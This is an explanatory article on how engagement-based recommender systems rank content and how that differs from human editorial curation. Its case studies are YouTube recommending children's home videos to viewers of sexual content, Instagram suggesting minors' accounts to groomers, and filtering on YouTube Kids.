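# Automated content recommendation compared with human editorial curation

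## How a recommender ranks content and what an editor does differently

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting what the user will do with each one. Recommenders fill the YouTube home page, the rows of titles on Netflix and Disney+, and the main feeds of social networks such as X (formerly Twitter). Editorial curation is a much older way of doing the same job, in which people use their judgement to select and place content and are accountable for the result. The usual example is the front page of a newspaper, but people who schedule a television channel or pick the top stories in a news app are also curators.

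Recommenders and editors both exist because there is far more material than anyone could look through. A recommender ranks items mostly on predicted behaviour, while an editor also considers who will see an item, what will appear next to it and what happened that morning. People disagree about how much this difference matters in practice, and it is hard to discuss well without some idea of how the software works.

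### From billions of items to a few dozen

Careful prediction takes a lot of computation, so large recommenders work in stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training methods for such systems, lists three usual stages. Candidate generation uses fast, rough methods to pull a small set of possibly relevant items out of billions. Ranking runs heavier models over that set and scores each item on measures such as the chance of a click or the time the user is likely to spend on it. Re-ranking then adjusts the order to serve other aims, such as variety, fairness and revenue.

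X's recommender is the easiest deployed example to follow from outside, because the company has published large parts of its code, first in 2023 and several times since. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) uses the 2025 release, about 615,000 lines, to trace what happens when a user opens the For You feed. The software gathers some 1,700 posts from accounts the user follows and accounts they don't. Machine-learning models predict how the user will react to each post. Filters before and after the ranking remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged for safety. The last step blends the remaining posts with advertisements and other suggestions.

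Recommenders in quite different businesses share the same basic structure. *DRanker* (2026) describes the Disney+ home page, where upstream systems propose films and series for each profile, and a ranking model gives every title an engagement score and an expected length of engagement. Engagement means measured user behaviour, such as clicks, viewing time, likes, comments and shares. *MetaStrategy* (2026) describes an online shopping system that fills a few dozen places from hundreds of candidates.

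### Patterns without reasons

A recommender bases its predictions on logs of past behaviour. In an invented example, 1,000 people watched a video on fixing a dripping tap, and 200 of them (20%) also watched one on folding a fitted sheet. Only 2% of all the site's users watched the sheet video. People who watch the tap video are ten times as likely as the average user to watch the sheet video, so a recommender with these logs will offer it to the next person who watches the tap video.

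A person looking at the same numbers might guess that many of these viewers have just moved into their first flat, but the log doesn't record that. The recommender predicts the same next view whether the two videos are linked by a change in people's lives, a popular joke, or an earlier version of the recommender that happened to show them side by side.

Modern systems match users to posts with long lists of numbers instead of simple counts. X (2026) describes a common design in the notes to its May 2026 code release. One neural network turns a user's history into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for every post. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and a high total means a good match. With lists of only two numbers, a user at (0.9, 0.1) would match a post at (0.8, 0.2) with a total of 0.74, and a post at (0.1, 0.9) with a total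 of 0.18. Training adjusts the numbers until posts match the people who engaged with them. Nobody chooses what each number stands for, and it can be hard to work out after training.

This step only finds candidates. X then ranks them with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which it adapted from the language model Grok. The transformer's input is the user's recent engagement. In January 2026, the trade publication Social Media Today reported that this meant the last 128 posts the user engaged with.

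Some recent recommenders are built on language models, which bring in a good deal of general knowledge about what films and videos contain. *PLUM* (Yi, Baugher and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind and YouTube adapted a language model to propose videos. Each video is written as a short string of codes, which the model can generate much as it generates words. *GenRec* (2026) describes a Netflix ranker that is also built on a language model. Training still mainly rewards these models for correctly predicting what users will do next. A model can represent very well that two videos are about grief, but it isn't trained mainly to judge whether this is a good evening to show them.

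### The weighted score

A single item can provoke many reactions, and a ranking needs one number per item. The usual solution is a weighted sum. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write it as

S = Σ w<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub>

where p<sub>k</sub> is the predicted probability that the user takes action k (a click, a reply, a share) and w<sub>k</sub> is the weight the platform gives to that action. An example with two items and two actions:

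| | Click probability | Share probability | Score if a share counts 1 | Score if a share counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Item B | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

If a click and a share both count 1, item A ranks first. If a share counts twice as much as a click, the two items tie, and if it counts five times as much, item B ranks first by a clear margin. The predictions are the same in all three cases, so better forecasting cannot settle which item deserves first place, and someone has to decide how much a share should count.

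Li and Gao describe estimating how users will react as forecasting, and setting the weights as "a judgment made by the platform". X's changes to its weights illustrate that judgment. In its 2023 code, a reply counted 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one reply counted as much as 27 likes. The weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. Social Media Today, drawing on an analysis by Business Insider, reported that copying a post's link now counted about 20 points, or 40 times as much as a like. On those figures, a 1 per cent chance that a user copies the link adds as much to a post's score as a 40 per cent chance of a like. Platforms adjust such weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted after the 2023 release, so both sets of figures show the weights only at the time they were published.

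Weights can also be negative. The model that X describes predicts fifteen actions, and some of them, such as blocking or muting the author or reporting the post, lower the score.

Because the formula adds actions together, any action can make up for the lack of any other, so a post that almost nobody will reply to can still rise on likes alone. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking and ran it in a simulation fitted to posts from the 2024 US election. In the real data, among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0 per cent of the replies, retweets and quotes on posts that linked to low-credibility websites, against 46.4 per cent on posts that linked to high-credibility ones, so the low-credibility posts relied more on quick reactions. Of the 2,083 sets of weights tried in the simulation, 74.3 per cent increased the advantage of the low-credibility posts. A different formula,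 which lowers a post's whole score if the model predicts few replies and quotes, cut those posts' share of exposure by about 8 per cent at a strict setting. The study relies on a simulation and judges credibility by the website a post links to rather than by the claim itself, so its figures are limited evidence. But they do suggest that the people who design a recommender influence its results through the form of the formula as well as the weights.

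People don't always set the weights directly. In *MetaStrategy*, a recent example, the weights on engagement, transactions and commercial value can change with every request, and a language model writes the strategy that combines them. People still decide what counts as a successful strategy.

After scoring posts, X lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already has one in the list, so that a single busy account cannot fill the screen. It also adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. Bekavac and Mayer found a default factor of 0.75 for this second adjustment in the 2025 code, though the company may use a different value in production. Each multiplier reflects a small editorial judgment about what a good feed looks like.

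### Engagement as a proxy

Platforms want users who are interested, satisfied and likely to come back, along with the revenue those users bring. Clicks are a convenient, measurable proxy for these goals because they arrive within seconds, in enormous numbers, and cost nothing extra to collect.

Engagement is an imperfect proxy for what people want, because they click, reply and linger for many reasons. 404 Media, a technology news site, gives the example of a user who sees an infuriating post and argues in the replies. X counts the replies as engagement and shows the user more posts like it. The site was reporting on a study in which researchers asked X users about their values and compared the answers with the posts they saw. Posts from accounts that users followed reflected their stated values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify correlated negatively with those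 values overall. That is a poor result for a system meant to show people what they want, even though stated values are also a proxy and people may well describe themselves as kinder and calmer readers than they are.

The companies have been working on this problem for years. The Disney+ ranker predicts how long a viewer will stay with a title as well as whether they will engage with it. Netflix designed *GenRec* to optimise long-term user satisfaction alongside business requirements. *Tokens are All You Need* (2026) reports that changes to a large video platform raised "satisfied engagement" by 0.80 per cent on the page where people watch videos. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a policy paper from a group of academics and industry practitioners, argues that platforms should go further, and that finding out what users value over the long term requires other kinds of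 data, such as surveys.

Better proxies would help a great deal, but they would all still measure how one user responds to one item. Some reasons for not showing an item don't depend on that response, and an editor's work begins to look different in kind from a recommender's when those reasons matter.

### What an editor does

Selecting stories is the part of an editor's job that most resembles a recommender's. An editor also decides how to present them, and can put a story at the top of a page in large type to show that it matters, or put two stories side by side to suggest a connection. An editor may leave out something accurate and certain to be popular because it would expose a private person, or because nobody has checked it yet. An editor may also hold a finished piece until the morning after an election, or run it early because a rival has the same story. Readers can complain about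 any of these decisions to a named person, who has to explain, correct or apologise.

Much of this consists of respecting what can be called contextual constraints, which are limits on showing an item that depend on who will see it, what appears around it, when it appears and what the audience has already seen, as well as on the item itself.

Suppose a local newspaper has a cheerful feature ready on the best places to swim in the river, and on Friday afternoon a boy drowns there. The editor pulls the feature because the boy's family and classmates read the paper, and because it would appear beside the report of his death. The feature is still accurate and well written, and a paper in another town could run it on Saturday without upsetting anyone. The editor might run it in three weeks, perhaps with an added paragraph on currents.

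If a news site publishes a report of a drowning and a feature about swimming in the same river, a recommender that ranks only by engagement would probably make the mistake of placing the feature next to the report, even though its predictions are correct. People who open the report are likely to open other stories about the river, and their clicks raise the feature's predicted click probability, so the software moves it up.

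Engineers also use the word "context", but in a narrower sense. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models to Overcome Recommender System Challenges* (2025) lists the time of day, the type of device and the user's recent interactions as contextual signals. These signals help predict what the user will do, but they contain no information about a boy in the river.

Some recommenders deliberately score each item without considering what will appear beside it. X's ranking model scores each candidate post against the user's history alone, so the other candidates cannot affect its score. X explains that this keeps a post's score the same whatever else is in the batch, so the software can store and reuse it. Later steps consider the list as a whole, but only for limited purposes such as removing duplicates and spacing out authors. The same code release also includes a module that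 takes sensitive content in the feed into account when placing advertisements. Software can therefore account for some relationships between neighbouring items when a company has a reason to build that in. It is harder to say which other constraints could be written into a formula, and with what drawbacks.

Recommenders and editors are closer than they may seem on the last of the editor's tasks, answering for the result. Bekavac and Mayer listed 13 points at which X's running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release does not contain, and the parts that decide which posts to filter and how to rank them were among the hardest to inspect. But X has published far more about its ranking than any newspaper has about how it fills a front page. In August 2026 it also began to let users download a file on how the ranking had affected their own posts, as Pensler reported in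 *Auf GitHub* for the German site ComputerBase. An editor's reasoning is not open to inspection either, but people can ask an editor about a particular decision and get an answer in words, though that answer may be self-serving.

### The limits of editors

Editors handle very few items. X's software considers about 1,700 posts when one user opens the feed, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need nearly five hours. Having an editor choose for each reader is therefore impractical for most of what people post online. The realistic alternatives to a recommender were a chronological feed, a simpler formula, or a much smaller selection for everybody.

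The New York Times publishes over 250 stories a day, and its home page has room for 50 to 60 at a time, according to *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms to curate its home page* (2024), a Nieman Lab article by Zhen Yang, a data scientist at the paper. Editors traditionally filled those places by hand several times a day. A page made this way is the same for every reader, including someone who saw the top story an hour ago or who lives two thousand miles from the event.

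Editorial curation can also spread a small group's biases very widely. According to MacDailyNews (2018), which reprinted parts of a New York Times report, a few Apple News editors at the time picked the top stories for roughly 90 million regular readers. They chose mostly from a list that three colleagues in New York had compiled that morning from the home pages and alerts of national news sites and from publishers' pitches. The report gave the use of human editors as one big reason Apple had avoided the controversies that troubled its rivals. But a routine like this favours what other national newsrooms already consider news. The selection is also influenced by an editor's background and politics, the owner's interests, the habits of the trade and the wish not to look foolish in front of colleagues, none of which readers can see on the page. With a recommender, somebody with access could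 at least examine the numerical record its bias leaves.

### Where people stand in the process

Few large services rely only on algorithms or only on editors. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules from its ranking, but it still uses weights, age limits, spam filters and an author rule, all chosen by people. At the New York Times, algorithms help fill nearly half of the home page. Nieman Lab describes three steps in that process: forming a pool of eligible stories, ranking them, and applying business rules, which are hand-written instructions that filter or reorder the output. Editors take part in every step and can overrule the result.

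So saying that a service "uses algorithms" or "has human oversight" tells us little. People can choose the pool, set the weights, write the rules, check individual items or look over the finished page, and these positions give them very different powers. An engineer who sets a weight for replies affects every user's feed, but does so months in advance and without seeing any of those feeds. The newspaper editor with the swimming feature sees the page and knows about Friday, but can change only that page. Personalisation makes it hard to both reach every user and see the resulting pages. When the Times began to use algorithmic modules, its editors and reporters complained that they could no longer tell whether their stories would appear on the home page, partly because the software hid pieces they had already read.

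## YouTube's recommendations of home videos of children, 2019

In 2019, three researchers found that YouTube's recommender had grouped families' home videos of children together and was recommending them to people who watched sexual content. Many of the videos were ordinary footage of children playing, and YouTube said that the vast majority did not break its rules. Checking each video separately would not reveal the harm, which came from what the videos appeared beside and who they were recommended to.

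### How the researchers found the group

Brazilian voters had recently elected YouTubers to office, and Jonas Kaiser, Yasodora Córdova and Adrian Rauchfleisch wanted to map how the country's channels connected to one another. *The implications of venturing down the rabbit hole* (Kaiser and Rauchfleisch, 2019) describes how they started with 451 channels, including political channels, conspiracy-theory channels and 250 of the most popular ones. They added the channels that the owners of those 451 recommended to visitors, which brought the list to 1,851. They then collected the "related channels" that YouTube automatically suggested at the time for each channel on the list, and repeated this for the newly found channels. After five rounds, they had a network of 12,341 channels.

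Researchers studying how YouTube channels clustered found about 50 that were sexually suggestive, some showing adult women and others showing underage girls. They collected the top 20 videos that YouTube recommended with each of the cluster's most popular videos. Some recommendations led to more suggestive videos of adults, while others led to channels made up mostly of videos of small children, often lightly dressed, such as a child swimming in a pool.

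The researchers opened only a few of these videos. Most had three or four views, but one had more than 250,000. Kaiser said in CBS News' *YouTube's Algorithm Keeps Suggesting Home Videos Of Kids To Pedophiles* that the only real difference he could see was that the child in the popular video wore less.

The three researchers took legal advice, reported the channels to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States, and gave their data to the New York Times. Max Fisher and Amanda Taub published the story on 3 June 2019, and the NZ Herald also carried it. Fisher and Taub reported that the researchers also had a server open videos and follow YouTube's top recommendations thousands of times. When the server started from sexual videos of adults, the recommendations often moved towards videos of younger women and in some cases ended with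 videos of young children.

Fisher and Taub also found one of the families. Christiane C., who lives in a suburb of Rio de Janeiro, was not worried when her ten-year-old daughter and a friend posted a clip of themselves in a garden pool. It had thousands of views within days and later reached 400,000. The number frightened her, but she learned why so many people had watched it only when a local organisation, which the newspaper had alerted, contacted her.

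### Harmless videos in a harmful list

YouTube doesn't publish the details of how it picks recommendations, so any explanation of the grouping is an inference from the results. The researchers believe that the software learned partly from viewers who sought out suggestive images of children. It could have done so through the kind of counting that linked the tap video to the sheet video in the earlier example.

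In a hypothetical example, two girls post a video of themselves in a pool. Thirty relatives and school friends watch it, and their other viewing has little in common. Twenty strangers with a sexual interest in children also watch it, and 15 of them have seen another family's beach video. This means 30 per cent of the pool video's 50 viewers have seen the beach video, compared with perhaps one in 10,000 of all users. Because the pool video's viewers are 3,000 times as likely as the average user to have watched the beach video, the recommender will offer one video after the other. Strangers who share the interest click, and each click strengthens the link between the videos. Although most of the original viewers are relatives and friends, their other viewing is too varied to have much effect on the recommendations.

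If several of those strangers also watch sexual videos of adults, the same calculation links the pool video to the adult ones, and the recommender starts offering it to people who never looked for videos of children. The software was doing well by its ranking objective, and Kaiser called the recommendations "disturbingly on point".

A reviewer deciding whether the pool video may stay on YouTube would rightly approve it, and would also approve the beach video and a clip from a gymnastics class. An editor who saw all three in a row, under a sexual video that the viewer had just finished, would refuse to publish them that way, even without a written rule against it. The row is objectionable only because of the videos that appear together and the person watching them. Deleting the pool video would be the wrong remedy, because the same video is perfectly suitable for a grandmother's home page.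 A filter that checks each video separately and approves all three cannot block the combination.

YouTube's policies included a ban on "aggregating videos of minors in potentially exploitative ways", according to *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families*, a statement the company posted on the day of the New York Times story. A user who had put the same videos into a playlist for the same audience would presumably have broken that rule. The statement includes no equivalent rule for the lists that YouTube's own software puts together.

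Later that month, Senator Brian Schatz asked at a hearing whether employees would have recommended these videos if they had been making the recommendations instead of computers. The printed record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* (2024), also contains an indirect reply from another witness, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, who said that people now have to define what they want from such systems "much more precisely" than before. Editors can usually recognise a bad page without such a definition.

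Human review would have been harder than Schatz's question implies. Employees who saw only one video at a time would have approved the pool video, just as the software did. To do better, they would have had to see the whole list of recommendations and know something about the person receiving it, and no workforce could check every list YouTube shows. The researchers looked closely at only about 3,000 of their 12,000 channels and attributed their discovery to "pure luck".

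YouTube's managers had also had a warning in February 2019, when Wired and other outlets reported that paedophiles were using the comments under videos of children to guide one another. YouTube turned off comments on tens of millions of videos but left the recommender running on them, and months later the recommender was promoting the video of Christiane's daughter. The managers had misjudged where the danger lay, and better software would not necessarily have prevented that.

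### Limits of the study

The network map gives little support to the idea that YouTube was leading ordinary viewers to these videos. Chains of recommendations led from more than half of the channels to the problem cluster, but most of these channels were more than ten steps away, and someone who starts with a Brazilian news programme is unlikely to make the right ten choices in a row. The stronger finding is about people who started much closer, with sexual videos.

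YouTube denied that any "rabbit hole" existed. Jennifer O'Connor, its product director for trust and safety, said it wasn't clear that the recommender took users in one direction or another. In a short interview excerpt, the Berkman Klein Center's *How YouTube was recommending kids’ videos to pedophiles*, Kaiser said that the algorithm doesn't force anyone to click but "creates the context where it's easier to go down that rabbit hole".

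The study can't settle that disagreement, because it recorded what YouTube recommended, not what people watched. Its map of 12,341 channels was based on channel recommendations, which YouTube said users rarely clicked. View counts are some evidence that people followed the video recommendations. A child's home video doesn't normally get 400,000 views, and YouTube said recommendations drove 70 per cent of all views on the site. Still, the New York Times report doesn't break down where the 400,000 views came from. Nobody outside the company could tell how many of those viewers had a sexual interest in the girls, and some may just have clicked on a popular video.

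Kaiser and Rauchfleisch say they deliberately made the work public without peer review, because a journal article would have taken at least a year and the children could not wait that long. They had also wanted to prevent anyone from replicating the study, since the instructions would have shown people how to find the videos. They described their method only after YouTube had made it unusable by removing the "related channels" feature. YouTube removed the feature while the newspaper was waiting for its comments, and explained that people seldom used it. The removal closed off one route to the videos, but it also prevents other researchers from checking the original map or repeating it to see whether things have improved.

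The evidence of harm to the children is weaker than the evidence that YouTube's recommendations grouped their videos together. Psychologists told the New York Times that showing such videos beside mainstream sexual content, with high view counts visible, could make a sexual interest in children seem normal. Some of the videos also linked to the children's social media accounts, which offenders could use to approach them. These risks are serious, but the newspaper reported no case in which a viewer of the videos later contacted a child. It did report that a very large audience had watched a ten-year-old girl while her family did not know why, and that her mother now saw no way to protect her except to forbid her to post anything.

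### What YouTube changed and what it refused

When the New York Times told YouTube what the researchers had found, the company removed several of the videos but left many others up, including some that fake accounts had apparently uploaded. The recommendations changed immediately, and some of the revealing videos no longer led to one another. YouTube said routine adjustments had probably caused the change.

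In its statement of 3 June, YouTube said that since January it had been limiting recommendations of what it called borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules without doing so. It said it had extended these limits to "videos featuring minors in risky situations" and, with the help of an improved classifier, had applied them to tens of millions of videos. Streaming Media's *YouTube Highlights Video Policies Meant to Protect Minors* noted that the statement did not define "risky situations".

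This remedy labels individual videos, although the problem lies in the context in which they are recommended. If the classifier marks the pool video as risky, YouTube recommends it less to everyone, including people who would have enjoyed it innocently. The recommender can still place a video in the wrong list if the video looks too ordinary for the classifier to mark. The classifier's great advantage is that it can work through tens of millions of videos, which a team of editors cannot do.

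Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked YouTube's chief executive in a letter on 6 June whether the company did anything to stop videos of minors from being "recommended after sexualized videos or based on patterns from predatory users". This would be a different kind of limit, based on the order of the videos and on the viewer, so YouTube could still recommend the pool video to the grandmother. In a later written question, Blumenthal asked Google, which owns YouTube, what specific steps it had taken. In its reply, Google repeated the limit on risky videos and mentioned no rule about what a video may follow or who may be shown it.

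It is also hard to tell how well the fix worked. Google told the Senate Commerce Committee that in the United States, views from recommendations of borderline content and harmful misinformation had fallen by more than 50 per cent, but it gave no separate figure for videos of children. When Blumenthal asked why the fall had not been 100 per cent, Google answered that the change was new and depended on people to help train the software, and that sweeping measures could catch content that only resembled the problem material. Kaiser said at the time that the first steps seemed good.

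The researchers had wanted YouTube to switch off recommendations on all videos of children. The company could already identify such videos automatically, according to the New York Times, but it refused because recommendations were the biggest source of traffic and creators relied on the clicks. Google told the senators that many videos with children in them come from child actors or from families who make video diaries, and are of no interest to offenders. It said a complete ban would stop these creators from finding an audience and building a business. Google thought a ban unnecessary when it could adjust for "the type of videos that are of concern".

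Critics thought the real reason was money. MIT Technology Review's *YouTube’s algorithm makes it easy for pedophiles to find more videos* concluded that YouTube had decided that the risk of upsetting its creators outweighed the benefit of no longer helping paedophiles. Senator Josh Hawley said in his office's *Senator Hawley Calls Out YouTube for Refusing to Stop Recommending Videos* (2019) that YouTube had admitted it could stop these recommendations and had chosen not to, because it would lose advertising revenue.

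Hawley introduced a bill to ban companies from recommending videos of minors, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to The Hill's *GOP senator introduces bill to combat child exploitation on YouTube*. ITIF (2019), an American technology think tank, objected that the ban would cover any amateur video of anyone under 18, so a young musical prodigy or a toddler doing something funny would lose the chance of a wider audience. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee the day Hawley introduced it, and ProPublica's tracking page, *Protecting Children from Online Predators Act of 2019* (2019), lists no later action.

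ITIF's argument about the prodigy and YouTube's about families who earn a living from their channels are reasonable, but they hardly apply to the girl in the pool, whose family had no business to protect and had never looked for an audience of strangers. YouTube might have treated small personal uploads differently from professional channels, or kept videos of children out of the lists beside sexual content, with much less harm to creators than a complete ban. In its published answers, YouTube compared only the complete ban with the classifier.

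### Instagram's recommendations of children's accounts

The 2019 researchers could see what YouTube's software recommended but had no access to the company's records of who received those recommendations. Lawsuits against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have since revealed internal figures of that kind. Those figures cover recommendations to follow a person's account, which are more directly dangerous because a follow can lead to a conversation.

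At an antitrust trial in May 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission presented an internal report that Meta executives had received in June 2019. According to Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025), Meta had looked at accounts it called "groomers" for their predatory behaviour towards children. Minors made up 27 per cent of the accounts that Instagram recommended to groomers, compared with 7 per cent of those it recommended to adults in general. Over three months, Instagram recommended two million minors' accounts to groomers.

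The gap probably has the same cause as on YouTube. Someone who has approached many children has a history full of children's accounts, and a recommender that predicts the next follow from that history will suggest more of them. Meta's analysts could label these users well enough to count them, so the company had at least part of what it needed to withhold the recommendations.

According to an internal slide quoted by Racket News, 22 per cent of these recommendations led to a follow request. This is evidence of actual behaviour, which the YouTube study lacked. The figure doesn't show how many children received a request, because it is a share of recommendations and Instagram may have recommended the same child to many accounts.

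Meta called the documents in the antitrust case old and out of context. It said that it had begun work in 2018 to restrict recommendations for potentially suspicious adults, and that since 2021 it had used technology to identify adults who showed suspicious behaviour, for example because a teenager had blocked them. Instagram does not recommend these adults and teenagers to each other. This is a contextual constraint already in use, since it depends on the pairing of viewer and account and still allows both to appear elsewhere. It protects children only from the adults the software identifies.

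How well it does so is in dispute. After Babel's *Meta’s Child Sex-Trafficking Problem* draws on a court filing about an internal audit from 2022, a year after the new technology arrived. The audit found that in a single day Instagram had recommended to teenage users 1.4 million potential violators of its rules on contact with children. Many of these people could be harmless, so the number is better evidence that the system has a gap than of how large the gap is. The article also dates the figure of two million minors to 2023, whereas Bloomberg Law's account of the document in court dates it to 2019. The earlier date is more likely to be right, which makes the figure weaker evidence about Instagram in recent years. Norring (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, cited unsealed records showing that Meta recommended children to groomers at "nearly four times" the usual rate.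 That matches the ratio of 27 to 7 and probably comes from the same report, so it shouldn't count as a second finding.

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that passages of his complaint made public the next month cited staff messages and presentations from 2020 and 2021, which showed that Meta knew of dangers in its "people you may know" feature, which recommended connections between adults and children. His investigators also set up accounts posing as children. Torrez said in WKNO's *Meta knowingly misled children and teens about safety, NM jury finds* (2026) that the profile of a supposed 13-year-old girl quickly drew a large following, mostly of men, and that Meta responded by sending the account advice on how to grow its audience and earn money from it. Torrez was suing the company, but the failure he described is much like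 the one in the YouTube case, where the software registered growth but not who was behind it.

Meta's lawyer told the New Mexico jury that the company designs its apps to connect friends and family, "not to try to connect predators". Nobody had shown that YouTube meant to serve paedophiles either, and in both cases a recommender could make such connections without anyone intending it. WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026) reported that the jury found against Meta on 24 March 2026 and set a penalty of $375 million. The verdict concerned misleading statements and unfair trade practices, not how the recommender worked.

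A judge came closer to that in August. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reported that Judge Bryan Biedscheid held Meta responsible for a public nuisance, partly because it had created an online environment that helped predators connect with children. He ordered the company to pay $567 million and, according to Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*, to tighten controls on adults' contact with minors. He also held that federal law and the First Amendment barred him from ordering changes to the algorithm. Meta said it would appeal.

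## YouTube Kids: automated filtering and collections approved by people

In the previous case, the home videos of children were harmless, and the harm came from the lists that YouTube's software built around them. On YouTube Kids, the company's separate app for young children, the whole audience is children, so the surrounding videos matter less and the main concern is whether each video is itself fit for a three-year-old. In 2018, YouTube began letting parents choose whether software or people would decide that.

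### How the app chose videos at first

YouTube launched YouTube Kids in the United States on 23 February 2015 (YouTube, 2015). In the announcement, YouTube promised parents videos "narrowed down to content appropriate for kids", which a child could search or browse under Shows, Music, Learning and Explore. Parents could turn off search, which left only the pre-selected videos on the home screen. YouTube didn't explain in the announcement how it narrowed down the videos. According to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *YouTube improves vetting options for YouTube Kids content* (2018), software approved the videos, and people got involved only when the software or a user flagged one.

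Relying on software let the app offer videos on an enormous range of subjects. The manager who wrote the announcement mentioned that his three-year-old son loved videos of car washes, a subject that few children's broadcasters would cover at any length. The weakness was that the app relied on users to flag vile videos. A three-year-old doesn't know how to report a video, and a parent who does may not be watching.

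### The imitation cartoons of 2017

In November 2017, the New York Times reported that disturbing videos were getting past the app's filters. GBH (2017) retold the story of a mother who found her three-year-old watching "PAW Patrol Babies Pretend to Die Suicide by Annabelle Hypnotized", which used the puppies from a popular cartoon. Thubron noted in *YouTube for Kids criticized over disturbing videos appearing on the app* that the writer James Bridle had found similar videos. Many of them used knock-off versions of famous characters, and some had millions of views. People online called the affair Elsagate, after Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*, who appeared in many of the videos.

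*Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a cartoon in which Peppa Pig "accidentally" kills her father. The video had 1.3 million views and had been on YouTube since 2016.

A filter could miss such a video because the uploader chooses the title, tags and thumbnail (the small picture that advertises the video), and can copy all of them from a real episode. The fault lies in what happens in the story and how the story treats it. Suppose a real cartoon about a visit to the doctor and an imitation of it both contain a pig, a nurse, a needle and some crying. In the real one, the crying stops and the pig gets a sticker, while in the imitation the injections continue and the pig screams. A parent would notice the difference within a minute, but software that compares words, characters and colours has very little information with which to tell the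 two apart.

The same resemblance misleads a recommender because an imitation and its original attract many of the same viewers. The uploaders probably knew this, and they earned advertising money from the views.

Some months after the first reports, according to Sophos, BBC Newsround found a video on sharpening knives in the app and another with PAW Patrol characters screaming on a burning plane, and YouTube apologised again. In March 2018, conspiracy-theory videos turned up in the app. Fortune (2018) quoted YouTube's explanation that "human trained systems" screened the app and that no system was perfect. YouTube added that these videos had averaged just over 100 views each on YouTube Kids. Their small reach is reassuring, but it also suggests why waiting for complaints works badly, since a hundred views by small children may not produce a single report.

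### How often a toddler would meet such a video

Papadamou and colleagues tried to measure the problem. For the first version of their study, they took search terms and channels from a Reddit forum about Elsagate, added popular videos from five countries, and followed YouTube's recommendations for up to three steps. This gave them 133,806 videos.

Two of the researchers and one of 66 students then labelled each of 2,500 videos by hand. They called a video "disturbing" if it was aimed at children aged one to five but contained, for instance, sexual hints, frightening scenes or children hitting each other. The definition was broad enough to include children driving or eating huge portions of junk food. "Restricted" videos were unfit for anyone under 17, "suitable" ones were fine for toddlers, and "irrelevant" ones were aimed at other audiences. The label depended partly on the intended audience,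 so a cartoon with a mild fight counted as irrelevant if it was made for ten-year-olds but disturbing if it was made for toddlers.

The researchers trained a classifier on these labels, using each video's title, tags, thumbnail, viewing statistics and simple features such as length. It chose the correct label out of four 61.3 per cent of the time. Adding 45 still frames from each video slightly reduced its accuracy. When the researchers merged the labels into two, appropriate and inappropriate, accuracy rose to 82.8 per cent, or 84.3 per cent in a revised version of the study.

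To estimate what a child would meet, they wrote a program that behaved like a toddler clicking at random. It searched for a term, opened one of the first ten results, and followed random recommendations for ten steps. The two versions of the study reached very different results:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 82.8% | 84.3% |
| Share of collected videos classed as inappropriate | 8.6% | 1.05% |
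| Walks from harmless search terms that met an inappropriate video | 45% | 3.5% |

The researchers replaced their estimate of 45 per cent with 3.5 per cent for search terms from the Elsagate forum, with the offensive words removed. For other children's search terms, the figure was 1.3 per cent. The revision used a different sample and different search terms, so the fall mostly shows how much such estimates depend on method, and doesn't show that YouTube had become safer.

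But the lower figure may be too low. The researchers reviewed all 338 videos that the classifier had flagged during the revised walks and found that 84.6 per cent, or about 286, were disturbing. They also checked 300 of the 176,619 videos it had passed and found that 1.6 per cent, or about five, were disturbing. If that rate held for all the videos it passed, the classifier missed around 2,800 disturbing videos, about ten times as many as it caught. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only five videos. Still, when disturbing videos are rare, a classifier can do well on a test set but miss most of them.

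Both versions used videos from the main YouTube site, because the company offers no open interface for collecting videos from YouTube Kids. The results therefore don't show how often children encountered such videos in the app, but they do suggest that moderation on the main site was weak. By January 2019, 10.6 per cent of the disturbing videos in the first hand-labelled sample had gone offline, compared with 8.0 per cent of the suitable ones, although the disturbing videos had been up for more than two years on average. Uploaders may have removed some of these videos themselves.

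### The choices YouTube added in 2018

On 25 April 2018, YouTube (2018) announced three new options for the app. Beser, in *Introducing new choices for parents to further customize YouTube Kids*, explained that the version with software filters would stay for families who liked it. That left parents with four settings:

| Setting | Who selects | What the child cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | Software, with people checking flagged videos | Videos that the filters reject or the parent blocks |
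| Search off | YouTube Kids staff, who verify channels | Search, and recommendations from the rest of the app |
| Collections | Partners such as Sesame Workshop and PBS Kids, or YouTube Kids staff | Channels outside the collections the parent picks |
| Approved content only | The parent | Everything the parent hasn't picked |

YouTube released the collections and the stricter search setting that week. The option for parents to approve content followed in September, first on Android, as YouTube announced in *New tools for parents and content for older kids* (2018).

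The settings differ most in how they treat videos that no person has reviewed. The standard version shows such a video unless the software rejects it, while the other three leave it out until a person has chosen it or its channel. An imitation Peppa Pig cartoon from an unknown uploader could pass the standard filter by resembling the real show, but that would not be enough to get it into a PBS Kids collection.

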